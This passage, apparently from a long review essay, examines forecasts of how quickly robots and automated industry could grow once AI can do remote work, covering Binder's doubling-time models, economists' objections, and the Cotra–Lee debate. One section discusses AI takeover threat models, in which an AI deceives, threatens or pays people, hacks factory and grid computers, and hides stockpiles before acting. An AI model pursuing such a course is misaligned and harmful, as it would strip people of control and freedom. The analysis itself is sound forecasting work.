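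Binder also drops the assumption that production methods stay the same. Fully automated companies wouldn't need offices, and they could copy the best-run plants. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because making a machine last 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery per ton, which would be a good trade if labour were almost free. Altogether, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

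Binder is most confident about the gain from removing what exists only for human workers. That change alone gives a doubling time of about nine months, assuming construction at the fastest speed yet demonstrated and no time spent on permits. The other gains depend on rougher estimates, such as how flimsy a machine can be before it breaks too often.

Some readers think even these estimates are far too slow. An engineer commenting on Binder's third part argued that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. He calculated that an economy of machines a fifth of the normal size would double in about five weeks. It could keep multiplying while using a small part of its capacity to make full-sized goods. But some processes, such as heating, don't speed up this way, and nobody has built a complete miniature industry, so five weeks is much more speculative than a year.

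Davidson and Hadshar proposed days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings, because fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. A reader of their Forethought post objected that evolution doesn't find the fastest possible design, and that the post underrated what superintelligent AI could invent. Davidson and Hadshar conceded that "upper bound" was wrong, but added that the true limit could also be slower, because a fruit fly can't rebuild an economy.

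### If some tasks still need people

The models assume that machines can do every task from the start, which may not be true for years after AI can do all remote work. Binder replies that a few exceptions would matter less than they seem to, because people could leave all the other tasks to machines and concentrate on those. If people must do a share h of the work, and everyone moves to it, output can grow by a factor of

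1 / h

before it needs more workers. For one task in 20, h is 0.05 and output can grow 20-fold. That takes a little over four doublings, by which time, Binder expects, AI will probably have found ways to automate the rest.

The reply works well for tasks that almost anyone can learn, such as swapping a failed module under AI guidance. It fails if most people can't or won't do the remaining work. If only a fifth of the workforce can do it, perhaps because the others live too far away or prefer jobs in care, output can grow only by a factor of 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. If only one worker in 20 has the skill, and those workers are already busy, output can't grow at all until AI trains more people or replaces them.

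It also fails when extra people can't speed up the human part. If an inspector has to watch a new chemical plant run safely for six months, hiring a hundred more inspectors won't shorten the wait. This kind of task acts like a longer construction delay.

How quickly automation happens matters as much as how complete it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises the same review, finds that partial automation could cause explosive growth if it happened within about ten years. For example, a 20-fold rise in output means growth of 35% a year if it takes ten years, but only about 10% a year if it takes thirty.

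### What economists doubt

Economists who study full automation mostly agree with Binder that it would speed up economic growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate even if AI didn't automate research. Binder argues that much lower forecasts, such as a 1% gain in US output over a decade, assume that AI barely improves. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether full automation will happen.

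But some economists' doubts apply even if it does. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers high confidence unwarranted because the predictions extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. This is also a fair criticism of Binder, whose tables describe an economy that grows a few per cent a year. Nobody has seen machinery production rise to about 16 times its usual share of output. The closest comparison is wartime economies, where governments placed the orders.

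The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth, and that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to increase output 30-fold. Binder has a good answer to the first point, which is that past growth depended on a workforce nobody could manufacture. The second point is partly right, as his own result for oil shows. But a 30-fold increase is almost five doublings away, which leaves some time to switch to other materials and energy sources.

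People are also measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, whereas most economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices. If factories made ten times as many machines and sold each for a tenth as much, their revenue would stay the same. Physical output could therefore grow very fast while GDP grew much more slowly.

### Investors and governments

Binder's planner always builds whatever makes the economy grow fastest, but real investors have to believe that they will make money. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero describes an economy that could settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. With sensible share prices, it stays at the low level, and investors have to be temporarily overoptimistic to fund the move to the high one. If they become realistic too early, the transition fails even though the technology works.

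This seems a serious possibility if robots take several years to pay for themselves. It is less worrying if they do so within a few months, because even cautious investors would then want to buy them. But profits might not stay that high, since each new factory would push down the price of what the others sell.

One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the products: "who is buying a car every other day?" Ordinary demand looks sufficient for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Further growth would need other customers, such as governments in an arms race.

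Governments could also slow the growth in robots. Binder thinks they would find it very hard to stop that growth, because a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. He gives the example of two equally large economies that can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

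Competition of this kind makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth everywhere. Governments can cause long delays without banning anything. In Binder's model, raising the average construction delay from six months to a year postpones the first doubling from 4.3 years to 5.8, and disputes over planning permission or power lines could easily add those six months. A permissive country would also need AI, chips and machine tools, and the few countries that make the best ones could refuse to sell them. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo 2026) argues that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

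## How long do forecasters expect the delay to last?

Forecasts of the delay range from about a year to about forty years. Ajeya Cotra expects machines to be able to do everything needed to make more AI within a year or two of AI beating experts at all remote work. Timothy Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were smart enough for this within ten years, but he thinks the physical machines will probably take about fifty. Some published forecasts differ only because they predict different milestones, but Cotra and Lee are predicting the same one. They disagree about robot hands, repairs, unwritten know-how and how fast a smarter AI could learn.

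### What each forecast dates

A forecast may give a date for a useful robot, millions of robots, or self-sufficient AI. A useful robot does some job well enough that a customer keeps paying for it, and a few already exist. Making millions of robots also requires factories and gearboxes. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 1.5 million to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if good control software arrives at the end of 2027.

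Self-sufficient AI is a much harder target. In January 2026 Cotra defined it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into chips and replace one another as they wore out. An AI that knew how to do all this wouldn't qualify if people still ran the power stations, because the robots wouldn't be in place. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

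Vague terms can hide large disagreements. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where seven of the ten speakers expected AI that could do "everything humans can do" by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five held both views. When Cotra pressed some of them, they said AGI more or less existed already.

### Cotra's six milestones

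Cotra measures automation by how much an industry's output would fall if all its human workers disappeared. Farm output would still fall by 100%, because a combine harvester sits idle without a farmer. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she names three points on the way to full automation. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Milestone | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | Losing the people cuts output by 99% |
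| Parity | Losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | Losing the AI cuts output by 80%, losing the people by 60% |
| Supremacy | People get in the way | Losing the people raises output by 5% |

The two losses at parity add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Machines reached supremacy some time ago in chess, where a person who helps a program can only slow it down.

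Cotra applies the milestones to two activities, for six in total: AI research, which is mostly computer work, and AI production, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power stations and everything else an AI runs on. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy or may have passed it, though nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to an AI that could barely do it. She guesses that parity could follow about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

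By then, she expects AI to need far less data to learn new skills than it does today. Reaching the same milestones in production would mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. The time between the research and production milestones is therefore close to the robotics lag.

Machines would count as adequate in production even if they made only a hundredth as many chips as people and machines make together. To be self-sufficient, they would also have to replace themselves faster than they broke. That is somewhat more than adequacy requires, but much less than being able to do every job as well as a person.

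### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated this milestone. Cotra again thought it would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Forecasters disagree first about how much robots' bodies hold them back. Cotra suspects that poor control is a bigger problem than poor hands, though she wants to know whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great hand. Lee thinks the human hand may have a lasting advantage because living tissue repairs itself. He compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in many ways, although nobody can build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and lands on a branch. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison when he spoke to Luisa Rodriguez in September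 2025, saying that aircraft are useful even though they still can't heal after a century of development. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks.

Reliability seems to matter more to Lee's forecast. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that production and cost become predictable once manufacturing takes off, but said breakdowns do not become predictable. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts five years, 50 million will eventually be working. If each lasts six weeks, like the hands Tesla reportedly used for sorting parcels, only about 1.2 million will be. Replacing just the worn part would help a lot, but someone or something has to do it. Lee adds that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly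 ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

Forecasters also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning.

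Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this know-how because automating the work would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable, since most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already and replacing the remaining people might not make the factory run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips.

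Lee's thought experiment makes gradual automation look a little harder than it would be, since real experts would still be there to answer questions while the AI learned. His point is stronger for the thousands of small suppliers further up the supply chain. A company that makes one special valve for chip factories may have a dozen people who know how to make it, and nobody has much reason to spend millions automating their work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do such jobs, much as one language model learned to write both essays and code. If they can't, a shortage of one valve could stop the whole chain.

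*AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) argues that extra intelligence would speed up the trial and error less than people think. George Hotz, the entrepreneur who wrote it, has a company that sells a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, and a device fails at random after 20 minutes. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make, however intelligent the customer is.

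These delays limit how quickly engineers can learn from one version of a product and make the next. If a part needs 20 versions, one after another, and each takes three months, the process takes five years. An AI that learned four times as much from each version would need only five, or 15 months. It could also test many variations at once. Hotz is right that intelligence doesn't make the boat go faster, but it can reduce how often engineers have to wait for it. Nobody knows how large that reduction would be for robots, and much of the difference between a ten-year delay and a fifty-year one depends on it.

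### Which track record to trust

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change and people who expect fast change start from different histories. The slow camp points out that rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for over a century, through electricity, television and the internet. The fast camp looks at the past 10,000 years, in which growth sped up many times over. Each camp can also readily explain why the other is mistaken, because the slow camp has heard predictions of a revolution before and the fast camp has heard about bottlenecks that turned out to be minor. As a result, arguments about how robots might build robots change few minds.

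Recent forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had underestimated it most. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, one researcher said it wouldn't be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude less than two years later, in November 2026.

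Hardware forecasts, by contrast, have often been too early. Musk has repeatedly postponed Optimus, and Lee admits he once expected Starship's delivery robots to be everywhere soon. The two track records support Cotra's view of how soon AI will be clever enough and Lee's view of how long useful machines will take to follow, but neither covers a period in which a very capable AI was designing the machines.

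### Other dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI soonest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point where a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI, which is close to Cotra's parity. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all office work.

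In his 2025 interview, Kokotajlo, one of the authors, said companies with superintelligent AI would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, machine tools and mining equipment. They would pay millions of people to do the early construction work while the AI coached them through their phones. He expects the AI to learn to control robots very quickly and thinks production will be the bigger bottleneck. According to Rodriguez's summary, he expects a robot economy within months. That looks too fast for a large one, because Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant would alone take six to ten months, and the robots would also need a supply of gearboxes.

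*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and governments also limit robot production. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that economic growth in the scenario reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33 and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. Countries cap growth at one doubling a year. According to a footnote quoted by a reader, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, or one doubling every 16 months. Binder's economy can grow that fast only if it reinvests nearly everything, so the scenario assumes much better technology than today's.

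*Android Dreams* (2025), by a former member of Tesla's Optimus team, forecasts slower progress and gives more detail about robots. Until 2030, it expects companies to automate narrow jobs one at a time, such as folding hotel towels, and the leading firm to have just over 100,000 robots at work. From 2027, humanoids learn harder jobs from videos of people. In 2031, robots can do most tasks about as well as an average person, in places they have never seen. By 2045, robots account for half the world's economic output. The author also expects them to outnumber people by then, according to a post reproduced in *Research Notes*.

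Part of this scenario has happened ahead of schedule. In the scenario, humanoids in the late 2020s still can't work in a new kind of workplace without video from one like it. Figure's robots already complete 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes, but only chores they have trained for elsewhere, so they fall well short of the general robot the scenario describes for 2031.

Morgan Stanley predicts that a billion humanoids will be in use by 2050. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* objects that this would take growth of 69% a year for 25 years, whereas smartphone use grew by 30% to 40% a year for nine years at its peak. The required rate has since fallen, because factories will probably have shipped about 70,000 humanoids over 2025 and 2026. Reaching a billion by 2050 from there would take growth of about 49% a year. Humanoid numbers are currently growing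 much faster than that, but no product has kept up 49% annual growth for a quarter of a century.

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every January. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped for them by 2040. He expected an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2035. At the start of 2026 he also predicted that the hands on working robots would still be far worse than human hands in 2036. If he is right, Cotra's ten-year forecast could come true only if hands that poor are good enough.

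| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year, if control software arrives in late 2027 | End of 2030 |
| *Android Dreams* | Robots about as capable as an average person | 2031 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
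| Brooks | Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest |
| *Android Dreams* | Robots produce half of world output | 2045 |
| Morgan Stanley | A billion humanoids in use | 2050 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years |

Most of the forecasts in the table are compatible, but Cotra's and Lee's directly contradict each other. Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027, Denain and Rivière about 2030 and Lee about the 2070s, because a world with many millions of robots might still need people at every mine.

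Economists tend to expect less growth from the same technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of them expect growth to be capped because power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build. In the Epoch AI podcast, the researchers extrapolated current trends to about 10% growth a year by 2035, and joked that economists would call that insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

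### A way around conventional robots

Superintelligent AI might not need steel robots. Cotra can imagine it directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. A reader of Forethought's post on the industrial explosion argued for something similar, because living things already multiply in days without a global supply chain. If this worked, the shortage of gearboxes and the wear on robot hands would hardly matter.

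The main objection is that the AI would have to build its designs, see how they failed and try again, because nobody can yet calculate exactly how a new biological system will behave. People or laboratory robots would have to do those experiments, so this shortcut would also depend on them at first. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some such technology but that developing it could take decades.

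Cotra replies that nobody can confidently rule out a much faster route, because nobody knows how many experiments a mind far better than any scientist's would need. That is a good reason to leave some probability on very early dates, but weaker support for expecting an early date. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill place atomically precise manufacturing third, after AI-directed human labour and robots that build robots.

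### What a long delay would protect against

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a condition for AI deliberately causing human extinction, because an AI that still needs people to run its power stations would destroy itself by killing everyone. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) makes a related argument against *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kaveh argues that moving the materials for a machine civilisation across the world takes a long time, and that an AI could hardly prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed.

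The argument works fairly well against that date, but it doesn't rule out AI taking control while people are still alive and working. An AI could pay people, deceive them, threaten them or win them over. It could also break into existing machines, including the computers that run factories and power grids. Needing human labour would give it a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them free. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. A takeover that soon would have to rely on people and existing machines, because the world will have at most a few hundred thousand humanoids by then.

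It may also be hard to tell when this dependence has ended. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential. An AI could be unsure too, and might wait or build up hidden stocks of parts before testing whether it can do without people.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. Those who want faster progress often expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while those who fear disaster expect upheaval within a few years or even months and would like to stretch that to ten years. The two groups want opposite policies from governments mainly because their forecasts differ so much.

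### The value of a head start

A country that begins a robot build-out first gains more if robots multiply quickly. If two countries start from the same size and grow at the same speed, the leader's advantage is

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(head start / doubling time)

Binder describes a case where output doubles every year, so a leader with a two-year head start produces four times as much as the follower. If output doubled every four years instead, the same head start would let the leader produce only 1.4 times as much. Slow growth would also leave the follower more time to copy the leader's methods.

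The size of a country's industrial base matters as much as when it starts. A country with four times its rival's base could start two years later and still draw level if output doubled every year. This is important for China, whose companies ship nearly all the world's humanoid robots. One branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has China edging ahead largely because it builds more robots. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, since it could order factories to convert and overrule objections to new power lines. A lead in AI software may also be less secure than a lead in factories, which can't be stolen the way a model can. Kokotajlo thinks China could plausibly steal an American company's best model.

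Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's output could be worth a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A rich economy takes roughly that long to double at normal growth rates. But extra factories don't automatically produce 30 years' worth of inventions, and a weaker country with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. The larger danger may come earlier, if a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind acts while it still can.

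### What to look for by 2029

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to measure. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, their cost and how easy they are to repair. The thresholds below are rough suggestions based on the state of robots in late 2026.

| Measure | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
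|---|---|---|
| Hands with many joints | Last a year of factory work | Still wear out within months |
| Humanoid output | 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, mostly for physical work | Growth stalls, or most still entertain and greet visitors |
| Repairs | Robots replace one another's worn parts | Broken robots go back to the maker |
| Unfamiliar jobs | Robots manage most after brief instructions | Each job needs months of new data |
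| Chip plants and power stations | The number of people they need falls steadily | People remain essential for the last 1% to 5% of the work |

If fixed arms and driverless trucks spread rapidly but humanoids didn't, Cotra and Lee would interpret the outcome differently. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work of making AI, while Lee would see a sign that people were still essential for carrying parts to the machines and fixing them. Cotra wants a count of the people that AI production still needs, which would help settle this. Robot production is easier to track, and the forecasting site Metaculus opened questions on it alongside Epoch's report.

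The best test of these forecasts will come if AI surpasses top experts at office work by about 2028, as Lifland and colleagues predict. Cotra's lag of a year or two would then imply that robots should be running whole mines and chip factories by about 2030. If people are still crawling under buildings to connect cables several years after that, with superhuman AI giving the instructions, Lee's forecast of a delay lasting decades will look much more likely.
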